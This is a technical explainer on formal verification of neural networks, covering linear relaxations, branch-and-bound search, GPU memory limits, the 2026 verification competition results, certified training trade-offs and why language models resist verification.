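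All these extra inequalities are cutting planes, constraints that remove impossible points from a relaxation but no real ones. Verifiers can also obtain them from case splitting. In the example with the third neuron ReLU(x1 − 0.5), that neuron is never on when the other two are off. With s = 1 for "on" and s = 0 for "off", this becomes s1 + s2 ≥ s3, a linear constraint that the verifier can add to the whole query. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe BICCOS, an extension of the alpha-CROWN family that derives constraints from implications found during splitting. The added constraints tighten the initial bounds and reduce later splitting.

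### What relaxations can and cannot bound exactly

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, so perhaps every function has a network that a fast method bounds exactly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies when such a network exists.

For functions of one input, the bounding method matters a great deal. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, interval bounds give a maximum of 2, while CROWN's linear upper bounds on the two terms add up to exactly 1, the true maximum. Baader and colleagues proved that linear bounds, unlike interval bounds, can be exact for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, given a suitable network. Multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds for all piecewise linear functions of one input, convex or not, with a single layer.

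The triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU separately. No ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2), the larger of two inputs, has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. The usual network is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives it an upper bound of 1.5, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. A relaxation that bounds the ReLU together with x2 gives the true maximum, 1.

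Multi-neuron relaxations also have a limit. Mao and colleagues proved that even a verifier that computes the best possible convex relaxation of each whole layer can have an arbitrarily large error on some networks. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 might compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in its first layer, then the smaller of the two in the rest of the network. The output is always zero because at least one of the two values is always zero. But the first layer can produce both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any convex set that contains its outputs also contains (½, ½). The relaxation therefore has to allow an output of ½, and multiplying the last weights by 1,000 raises this to 500.

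Relaxing several layers at once doesn't solve the problem. Adding enough layers that pass values along unchanged ensures that no group of layers the verifier relaxes together spans both parts of the network. Mao and colleagues showed that this makes any method limited to a fixed fraction of the layers fail, even if that fraction is close to one. Unlike the hardness results, their theorem doesn't depend on an assumption about P and NP, and it also covers relaxations that are impractical to compute. They checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

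The first of their two remedies is to rewrite the network so that it clips its output to its exact range. This requires already knowing the range that verification is supposed to find. It also isn't evidence for multi-neuron relaxations, because after the rewrite even intervals are exact on the chosen input set. In the example, the output 2 − ReLU(2 − y) always equals y, and intervals give it an upper bound of 2.

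The other remedy, splitting the query into cases, is more useful. To reach exact bounds, branch and bound needs at worst no more cases with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with separate relaxations, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer. This comparison leaves out the much greater computation that the layer-by-layer relaxation needs to bound each case. It also assumes that the verifier keeps splitting until its bounds are exact, whereas real verifiers stop once the bounds prove the property.

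### How errors grow with depth

An error in one layer widens the ranges in the next. Suppose the example network continues with another neuron, ReLU(y − 2.5). Because property A is true, this neuron is always off. With CROWN's bound of 3, its input appears to reach 0.5, so the verifier treats it as unstable and allows outputs up to 0.5. With interval bounds, that limit rises to 1.5. The bounds for later layers then include the effects of outputs that this neuron never produces. Wider ranges also make the lines fit the ReLU less tightly, since the gap between the upper line and the ReLU grows in proportion to the range.

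Intervals lose accuracy even without ReLUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with a layer that turns x1 and x2 into their sum and difference, as the example network does. Applying the layer twice gives 2·x1 and 2·x2, which range from −2 to 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. The true range doubles every two layers while the interval range doubles every layer, so after 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times too wide. CROWN remains exact because it composes the layers before computing any range.

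They also measured the effect in real networks when they replaced CROWN's ranges for some hidden neurons with interval ranges, a change made to spread a verifier over two graphics processors. This moved the lower bounds on the outputs by up to 5.6 on a four-layer digit classifier and by up to 792 on a six-layer one. A shift of 792 would make the bounds useless for comparing the scores of two labels. Mixing intervals into a deep network clearly loosens the bounds a lot, but one network per depth is too few to establish how fast the effect grows.

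CROWN's error also builds up through unstable neurons. Salman and colleagues list this buildup among the likely causes of their barrier and expect it to be worst in very deep networks and in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly.

### Products and softmax

Bound propagation also runs on Transformers, the architecture behind language models, but two of their operations are harder to bound than a ReLU. Both occur in attention, which combines information from different tokens, the pieces of a Transformer's input. Attention first computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers derived from one by numbers derived from the other (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*). A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

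When both factors of a product can change with the input, the product isn't linear. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, the tightest convex relaxation of a·b allows any value from −1 to 1 at a = b = 0, where the product is 0. Splitting an unstable ReLU at zero gives two exactly linear cases, but halving the ranges of both a and b gives four cases, each with a quarter of the original error. No finite number of splits removes the error. Treating the factors as independent when they share inputs adds more error. For example, a token's attention score with itself can involve squares, and a method that treats the two factors of a square as independent allows negative values.

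Softmax makes every weight depend on every score in its row. With two scores that each range from −1 to 1, each weight ranges from about 0.12 to 0.88. Taken separately, these ranges allow the weights to add up to anything from 0.24 to 1.76, although the true sum is always 1. If each weight multiplies the value 10 and the products are added, the result is always 10, but the separate ranges allow anything from 2.4 to 17.6. Salman and colleagues' theory does not cover softmax, because it requires that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer share an input.

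## Why splitting into cases runs out of time and memory

When a complete verifier's bounds are too loose to settle a query, it splits the query into smaller ones, on which the bounds are tighter. Every split adds work, and some queries need more splits than any computer can carry out.

### The algorithm on property A

Branch and bound keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original query. It repeats four steps:

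1. Take a subproblem from the list and bound the network's output on it.
2. If the bound proves the property there, drop the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the bound is worst. If that input violates the property, return it as a counterexample and stop.
4. If it does not, split the subproblem in two and add both halves to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. The usual split picks an unstable ReLU and makes it "on" in one half and "off" in the other, so that it is linear in both and causes no more error. With CROWN's linear bounds, the verifier proves property A, that y is at most 2.5, as follows:

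| Subproblem | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | 3 | split on h1 |
| h1 off | 2 | proved |
| h1 on | 3 | split on h2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 2 | proved |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2 | proved |

With h1 off, only h2 contributes to y, and it is at most 2. With h1 on, h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly, but the relaxation of h2 only gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This bound reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1), where the true output is 2, so the verifier has to split again. The finished tree has three leaves, one fewer than the four activation patterns, because the bound for "h1 off" covers two patterns.

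### How the tree grows

If every path through the tree has to split all k unstable neurons, the tree has 2ᵏ leaves. Trees often stay far smaller, but they can grow exponentially even when the network isn't contrived. We can build a larger network by adding up the outputs of k copies of the example network, each with its own two inputs. The sum is never more than 2k, so the claim that it is at most 2k + 0.5 is true. For one copy, this claim is property A.

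CROWN bounds each copy by 3 until splitting lowers the bound to 2. The proof fails if even one copy is still at 3, so the bound must be 2 for every copy at every leaf. One copy takes three leaves, and the tree has to combine each of them with each leaf of every other copy, so k copies need at least 3ᵏ leaves. Ten copies have 20 unstable neurons and need at least 59,049 leaves, and twenty copies need at least about 3.5 billion.

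The choice of neuron also affects the size of the tree, since splitting a neuron that barely influences the output doubles the work for almost no gain. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching takes the best few candidates from that estimate and tests them with real bound propagation. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two rules, using the same bounding method, on 100 queries about a CIFAR-10 network. Filtered Smart Branching reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 seconds to 118.

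### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the range of an input. For property A, three ranges of x1 are enough:

| Range of x1 | CROWN's upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

Splitting one input's range can narrow the ranges of all the neurons that depend on it. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs and many neurons, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. It is impractical for a CIFAR-10 photograph, where halving each of the 3,072 input ranges once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

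Input splitting also depends more than ReLU splitting on the margin by which a property holds. The claim that y is at most 2 holds with no margin, and the three leaves of the ReLU tree prove it. No finite number of input splits can prove it, because any box that contains the corner (1, 1) also contains points on both sides of the line where h2 switches, and CROWN's bound on that box stays slightly above 2.

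### Multipliers for split constraints

A split helps fully only if the bounding method uses the new constraint. Linear programs can include it directly, but they are slow and hard to run on GPUs. Bound propagation is fast, but one such method, CROWN, takes its final maximum or minimum over the whole input box, including points outside the current case.

Suppose the example network has the third neuron ReLU(x1 − 0.5), and h1 and h2 are both off. Then x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, which together imply x1 ≤ 0, so the third neuron is off too. CROWN allows x1 to reach 1 and misses this. Beta-CROWN adds a multiple of each split constraint to the bound:

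x1 ≤ x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

This is valid for any nonnegative β1 and β2, because neither bracket can be positive in this case. With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere on the square. The verifier searches for good multipliers the same way alpha-CROWN searches for good slopes, and optimizes the multipliers and slopes together.

The multipliers also make the method complete. If the verifier creates the impossible case "h1 off, h2 off, third neuron on", increasing the multipliers lowers the upper bound on y without limit, which shows that the case contains no inputs. Plain CROWN cannot detect such empty cases, so branch and bound using only CROWN may never resolve them.

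On the same CIFAR-10 queries, with a limit of one hour each, an older verifier that solved linear programs took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36 percent. Beta-CROWN with the same branching rule took 226 seconds and timed out on 6 percent, and with the better rule it timed out on 3 percent. Beta-CROWN examined about 5,000 times as many branches per second as the older verifier. Much but not all of this gain comes from using a GPU. Xu and colleagues' verifier, which also ran on GPUs but lacked the multipliers, timed out on 17 percent.

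### Learning from finished cases

In plain branch and bound, proving one branch does not help prove the others. The BICCOS method turns each proved subproblem into a constraint on the whole query. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) found that these constraints are rarely useful in their raw form.

In the tree for property A, let s1 and s2 be 1 when h1 and h2 are on and 0 when they are off. The proved leaf "h1 on, h2 off" gives the constraint s1 ≤ s2, which every other leaf already satisfies. BICCOS therefore tries dropping some of the leaf's conditions and checks whether the proof still works. Here "h2 off" alone is enough, because y then equals h1, which is at most 2. This gives the stronger constraint s2 = 1, meaning that any counterexample must have h2 on. In a larger tree, this constraint would tighten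 the bounds even in branches where the verifier has not split on either neuron.

BICCOS explores the tree level by level, because leaves near the top have fewer conditions and give stronger constraints. It also begins with several shallow trees that split on different neurons, and shares the constraints among them. On 200 queries about networks for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, beta-CROWN proved 119 and BICCOS proved 125. No verifier could prove more than 168. A later rerun by some of the same researchers gave 121, so the gain on this benchmark is small. The gain was larger on one CIFAR-10 network, where the share of images proved rose from 47.5 to 54.5 percent.

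NeuralSAT borrows a similar idea, conflict-driven clause learning, from SAT solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible or already proved safe, it records a clause forbidding it. With the third neuron, one such clause is "h1 on, or h2 on, or third neuron off". If the search later reaches a branch with h1 off and the third neuron on, the clause forces h2 on without a split. The clauses cut off branches, but unlike the constraints in BICCOS, they do not tighten numerical bounds elsewhere. In the 2024 competition, NeuralSAT proved 138 of the ACAS Xu queries, as many as the tool that contains beta-CROWN. This result compares whole tools, so it is weak evidence of how much the clauses contribute.

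Learning of this kind would not make the query with 20 copies feasible. A proof in any branch has to settle all 20 copies, so each learned clause must include at least one neuron from every copy. Each clause therefore excludes at most one in 2²⁰ activation patterns, or about one in a million.

### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that fails on a whole subproblem often succeeds on part of it. CROWN's initial bound on the square is y ≤ x1 + 2. This proves property A wherever x1 is at most 0.5, so any counterexample must lie in the strip where x1 is between 0.5 and 1. Bounding the network again on this strip gives y ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof without any splits.

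*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier built around this idea. Its "relaxed" version shrinks the input box to fit the part that remains open. Its "complete" version also uses the constraints to tighten the limits of individual hidden neurons. Verifiers normally compute these limits once and reuse them in every subproblem, because updating them is slow. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing them can take 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for a lightweight update on the smaller box.

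Clipping can shrink the tree enormously. On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. But it also makes each subproblem more expensive:

| Benchmark | Version | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| controller stability | relaxed | 92.4 million | 99 s |
| controller stability | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s |
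| database and network systems | relaxed | 2.7 million | 1,194 s |
| database and network systems | complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

The gain is clearest on queries that previously could not be solved. One task is to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, stable over a large range of states. The verifier failed to finish in three days without clipping but took 22 hours with complete clipping. It still needed 1.1 billion subproblems.

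On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, beta-CROWN proved 119 queries, and BICCOS combined with clipping proved 131 on the same hardware. At most 49 of the queries that beta-CROWN left open are provable, and the combination proved 12 of them.

### Functions that are not piecewise linear

Smooth functions have no natural splitting point like a ReLU's zero, so the verifier has to choose one, and some error remains after every split. For x² with x between −1 and 2, the best straight line above the curve is too high by up to 2.25. Splitting at 0 reduces the largest error to 1, while splitting at 0.5 reduces it to about 0.56.

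*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to networks with functions other than ReLU, and to problems that combine a network with other nonlinear formulas, such as planning power flow through an electrical grid. Its method, GenBaB, computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. To choose which neuron to split, it reuses linear bounds to estimate the improvement with little computation. GenBaB doesn't stop the number of cases from growing. On a vision Transformer benchmark, beta-CROWN proved 59 percent of the queries, and adding clipping raised this to 61 percent.

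### Search order

The order in which a verifier visits subproblems matters most when the property fails, because one counterexample ends the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* presents Oliva, a tool that ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. It favours subproblems deep in the tree, where less relaxation error remains, and those whose bounds violate the property by the largest margin. One variant always follows this ranking, while another sometimes picks lower-ranked subproblems early in the search in case the ranking is misleading.

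Across 690 queries, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on MNIST networks and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The speedup was greatest for violated properties. If the property holds, a verifier without shared constraints has to close every leaf anyway, so visiting them in a different order saves no time.

### Memory

Bound propagation needs more memory than running the network. Besides the weights, the verifier stores matrices that describe how its bounds depend on each layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its largest weight matrix takes about 4 GB, but computing CROWN bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs used a peak of 26,826 MB. The GPUs in the 2026 competition have 16 or 24 GB.

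Two methods borrowed from the training of large models share the load between two GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, divides the weights, the bound matrices and the calculations. It halved peak memory to 13,513 MB per GPU, but on deeper networks it relies on interval ranges, which shifted the six-layer digit classifier's bounds by up to 792.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. Each GPU assembles one layer's full weight matrix when it needs it and deletes it afterwards, so the arithmetic stays the same and the bounds are identical to the last bit. The savings on wide, fully connected networks were smaller:

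| Width of layers | Number of layers | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB |
| 8,192 | 4 | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB |
| 4,096 | 8 | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |

These are reductions of 34 to 39 percent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's formula predicts only 12 to 21 percent for the four-layer networks. They attribute the difference to other memory that the single-GPU version uses, so part of the saving probably doesn't come from dividing the weights.

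Once branching starts, dividing the weights across GPUs hardly reduces memory use. The verifier keeps a separate set of slopes α for every subproblem it processes at once, and these alpha tensors soon take up more memory than everything else. For a six-layer digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, they took up about 1.5 GB. With 4,096 subproblems per batch, peak memory was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two, because communication between the GPUs needed more memory than dividing the weights saved. A vision Transformer with only 75,000 parameters needed 1,020 MB per GPU.

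The larger image networks follow the same pattern. CIFAR-100 ResNet-large has about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of alpha tensors, and its peak memory use rose slightly when two GPUs shared the weights. The verifier proved the property before any branching, so this result doesn't show that the method helps with large trees. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the alpha tensors next.

Smaller batches are a simpler remedy. With 512 subproblems per batch instead of 4,096, the digit classifier needed only 212 MB. Memory therefore limits how many subproblems a GPU can handle at once, and a verifier can use less memory by taking more time. Smaller batches stop helping when a network is so large that even one subproblem does not fit in memory.

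### What more hardware buys

Subproblems are largely independent, so twice as many GPUs can process nearly twice as many per second. This helps when a tree is large but feasible to search, as with the quadrotor. But if every additional undecided neuron doubles the tree, a thousand times as much hardware can handle only about ten more neurons in the same time.

In the quadrotor proof, the verifier processed about 14,000 subproblems per second. A tree has almost twice as many subproblems as leaves, so at that rate the query with 20 copies of the example network would take nearly six days, and the query with 30 copies more than 900 years. A thousand such machines would cut the 900 years to about eleven months, but five more copies would raise that to over two centuries. A tighter relaxation that uses the joint constraint on h1 and h2 bounds each copy by 2, so it proves the claim for any number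 of copies without splitting.

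## How large a network can be verified today

The tool alpha-beta-CROWN combines alpha-CROWN, beta-CROWN, BICCOS and related methods. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition it proved every query about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but solved only 123 of 200 queries on image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters. Parameter count, the usual measure of a network's size, is evidently a poor guide to what a verifier can handle.

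### Five meanings of "large"

A query can be large because it has many parameters, varying inputs or unstable neurons, because its input set is wide, or because of the kinds of nonlinear function in the network.

Parameters mostly affect memory and the time each round of bound propagation takes. They cause no relaxation error by themselves, because CROWN handles linear layers exactly. In VGG16, the 138-million-parameter photo classifier, about 103 million parameters sit in a single layer that feeds only 4,096 ReLUs. The first layer applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it has only 1,792 parameters but about 3.2 million ReLUs. Small networks can also be very hard to verify. Twenty copies of the example network have 120 weights in total, but a proof that splits ReLUs and uses CROWN's bounds needs at least 3.5 billion leaves.

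A query may vary only a small fraction of a network's inputs. VGG16 has 150,528 inputs, but some of its competition queries change a single pixel, which can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million ReLUs in the first layer. Another benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. A verifier can split a two-dimensional input set into small pieces, and five tools solved all of the benchmark's 32 queries.

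The number of unstable neurons determines how many cases a verifier may have to check. This number depends on the query as well as the network, so the network file alone is not enough to determine it.

The kind of nonlinearity affects how much error each neuron adds and whether splitting removes it. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran three GPU verifiers on networks for handwritten digits. Between them, the verifiers solved 2,308 of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks, but only 128 of 400 about networks that also used max pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values. The networks differed in other ways too, so pooling may not explain the whole drop.

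The networks in a competition benchmark on traffic signs use the sign function, which turns every number into 1 or −1. If the input to such a neuron can be above or below zero, its output can be either 1 or −1, however narrow the input range is. No tool proved any of the 45 queries. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 and left nine open.

The MetaRoom benchmark has image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, and three tools solved 99 of its 100 queries. Solving a query means determining whether the label stays the same under a tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further. Covering that movement would require a wider input set, in which each input may move further, and this would make more neurons unstable and loosen the bounds on each of them.

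The table shows how weakly parameters and results are related. "Solved" means that the tool found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| Two-input networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
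| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. A benchmark entered this track if at least half of the participants voted for it, which favours problems that many tools can attempt. Six less popular benchmarks, with 245 queries, formed an extended track.

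The organizers ran every tool on rented cloud machines. Each team chose one of three equally priced machines, and ten of the thirteen tools used the one whose GPU has 24 GB of memory. The people who proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which normally totaled at most six hours. The limit averaged 141 seconds per query across the regular track, but it was 20 seconds for safeNLP and averaged 20 minutes for VGG16.

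All benchmarks count equally towards the final score, however many queries they contain. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion. These are the results for the top four tools and SuperSimple, which finished ninth:

| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
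| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple, which never splits a query into cases, solved 46 percent of the queries on a machine with no GPU. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs, so more elaborate methods help mainly when a property holds. Konstantin Kaulen entered it partly to show which benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate good tools from simple ones. For example, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries on a malware classification benchmark.

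Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, running mostly on Opus 4.8. The tool combines bound propagation, optimized slopes, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based branch and bound that its makers describe as "maybe new". It solved 56 fewer queries than alpha-beta-CROWN, which is based on years of published research, and incurred no penalties for incorrect results. Building a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to. There is less evidence that the range of solvable problems has grown, since vibecheck mostly reimplements known techniques and outscored the winner on only two of the 24 regular benchmarks.

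*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with the same point system and choice of machines but only 16 regular benchmarks, so the two years' totals are not comparable. Alpha-beta-CROWN won both times. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although both reports list the same version of its code. The arrival of vibecheck, penalties for incorrect results, and PyRAT's move from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU could each explain part of the fall.

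### What the 94 percent consists of

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94 percent of the regular queries, but almost a third of those queries (1,080) come from safeNLP, whose networks have only one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. These networks classify sentences that a separate language model has already turned into 30 numbers each, and the queries do not cover the language model.

Leaving out safeNLP lowers the share only to 91 percent, so that benchmark isn't the main reason for caution. A stronger reason is that 190 of the 209 queries alpha-beta-CROWN left unsolved come from five benchmarks on the robustness of image classifiers. It solved 77 percent of the queries in those five benchmarks and 99 percent of the rest. Four of the five appear in this section's tables. The fifth, CORA, allows only 30 seconds per query.

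The results for four image benchmarks also show how much depends on the tool:

| Tool | VGG16 (18 queries) | CIFAR-100 (200) | TinyImageNet (200) | Vision transformers (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 18 | 160 | 177 | 123 |
| vibecheck | 16 | 158 | 178 | 111 |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 137 | 136 | 63 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 119 | 110 | 70 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 35 | 0 |

A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer queries hold, but this is weak evidence that they do. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every query with a known counterexample, so a wrong "holds" would be hard to detect. ACT also gave incorrect results on two other benchmarks.

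Such filtering makes any overall percentage hard to interpret. For the transformers, the designers dropped images on which a strong attack succeeded and images that a simple CROWN-like method could already prove. They also removed the easy proofs from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, which is probably why SuperSimple's solved queries there are all counterexamples. The tools would solve a larger share of an unfiltered set. The 94 percent therefore applies to a collection built to compare tools and does not estimate how often verification would succeed on a network in ordinary use.

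Designers also simplified many of the networks, which pushes the share up:

- The vision transformers have two or three layers, and batch normalization replaces the usual layer normalization, which is harder to bound. They classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.
- The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core. It reads images of 52 by 52 pixels.
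- In a benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor's controller, a small ReLU network stands in for the equations of flight, so that verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions.
- For a database index that normally consists of several networks in a tree, the designers trained one larger network instead, because most tools cannot represent the step that chooses between networks.

The competition also measures tools at their best, since developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their settings. König instead ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 networks from the research literature, with 100 images for each network. On the CIFAR-10 networks that use only ReLUs, at least one of the three GPU verifiers solved 2,364 of 2,500 queries, but all three solved only 1,048. Someone who runs a single tool with default settings may therefore solve far fewer queries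 than the combined results suggest. A low-ranked tool can also solve queries that the leaders miss.

### Training a network so that bounds stay tight

Certified training also helps by making the network itself easier to verify. The CIFAR-100 networks, for example, were trained using CROWN bounds.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are on the training images. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst nearby image that an attack can find. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it provides no guarantee. Certified training uses a bound on the loss for all nearby images, and repeats these steps:

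1. Take a training image and the box of all images within distance ε of it.
2. Pass the box through the network with interval bounds. This gives a lower limit on the correct label's lead over each other label.
3. Compute the loss as if all these lower limits occurred at once. No image in the box can have a higher loss.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this worst-case loss.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original interval method, which mixes two losses:

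κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss)

The weight κ falls from 1 to 0 during training while ε grows to its final value, because starting with the full box makes training unstable.

The example network shows what the method gains and what it costs. Suppose training can change the weight w on the second input:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The original network has w = 1. For any w between 0 and 1, the true maximum of y on the square is 2, while intervals give an upper bound of 2 + 2w. Reducing w from 1 to 0.25 lowers that bound from 4 to 2.5, which is just enough to prove property A without CROWN or any splitting. But it also lowers the network's output at the point (0, 1), which equals w, from 1 to 0.25. If the correct output there is 1, reducing w has made the network less accurate at that point.

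Intervals are the loosest bounds in common use, yet the best current methods for certified training rely on them. The bounds don't have to be tight enough for the final proof, because a complete verifier checks the finished network. Training on interval bounds alone still penalises a network for outputs it cannot produce, and newer methods try to reduce this penalty. SABR uses an attack to find a bad point near the training image, then bounds only a small box around that point. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss from an attack. Both methods' losses can be lower than the true worst case, so a low training loss does not by itself prove that the network is robust.

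### The price in accuracy

Researchers judge the result by two numbers. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that the correct label holds throughout the box. Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

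| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

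Ordinary training reaches well over 90 percent standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks trained for ε = 8/255 misclassify more than four in ten unaltered images and have a guarantee for only about a third of all images. Few developers would accept this loss of accuracy unless the guarantee were essential.

Even after training of this kind, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, that is about 35 days of computing without an answer. The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. Certified accuracy is 66.04 percent for the normal network and 60.28 percent for the wide one, but it would rise to 72.62 and 74.61 percent if every unresolved query turned out to hold.

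Verification timed out much less often on the networks trained for 8/255 than on those trained for 2/255, although the input boxes for 8/255 are four times as wide in every dimension. Training for the larger distance probably kept the bounds tighter, but it lowered standard accuracy by about 26 points. Many of the queries may also have been easy to refute.

Kaulen's competition benchmark contains 60 of these queries, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs. Certified training makes proofs easier, but for many images the bounds on these networks are still too loose without splitting.

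Most papers report only one setting per method, so it is hard to tell from the literature how much accuracy a network must lose to gain a guarantee. The same method can look better or worse depending on whether the setting favours standard or certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched automatically for each method's Pareto front, the set of settings for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, so part of the reported loss in accuracy came from poor tuning. SABR generally did best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. With every method tuned in the same way, recent progress looked smaller than earlier papers had reported, especially for larger values of ε.

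## Language models and weaker guarantees

Size is only one reason language models are hard to verify. Their main operations are difficult to bound, their inputs are text, and they generate long replies one step at a time. Nobody can write the most important properties, such as "never gives harmful advice", as a formula. Researchers therefore verify small transformers or single parts of larger ones, or accept weaker guarantees that scale to larger models.

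### Computation

A language model reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and outputs a probability for each possible next token. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try essentially all of them, because any input it skips could be the only violation.

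One proposal is to translate a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that existing algorithms can analyse. But the translation fills a table with a row for every string up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a limit of two tokens already requires about 2.5 billion rows.

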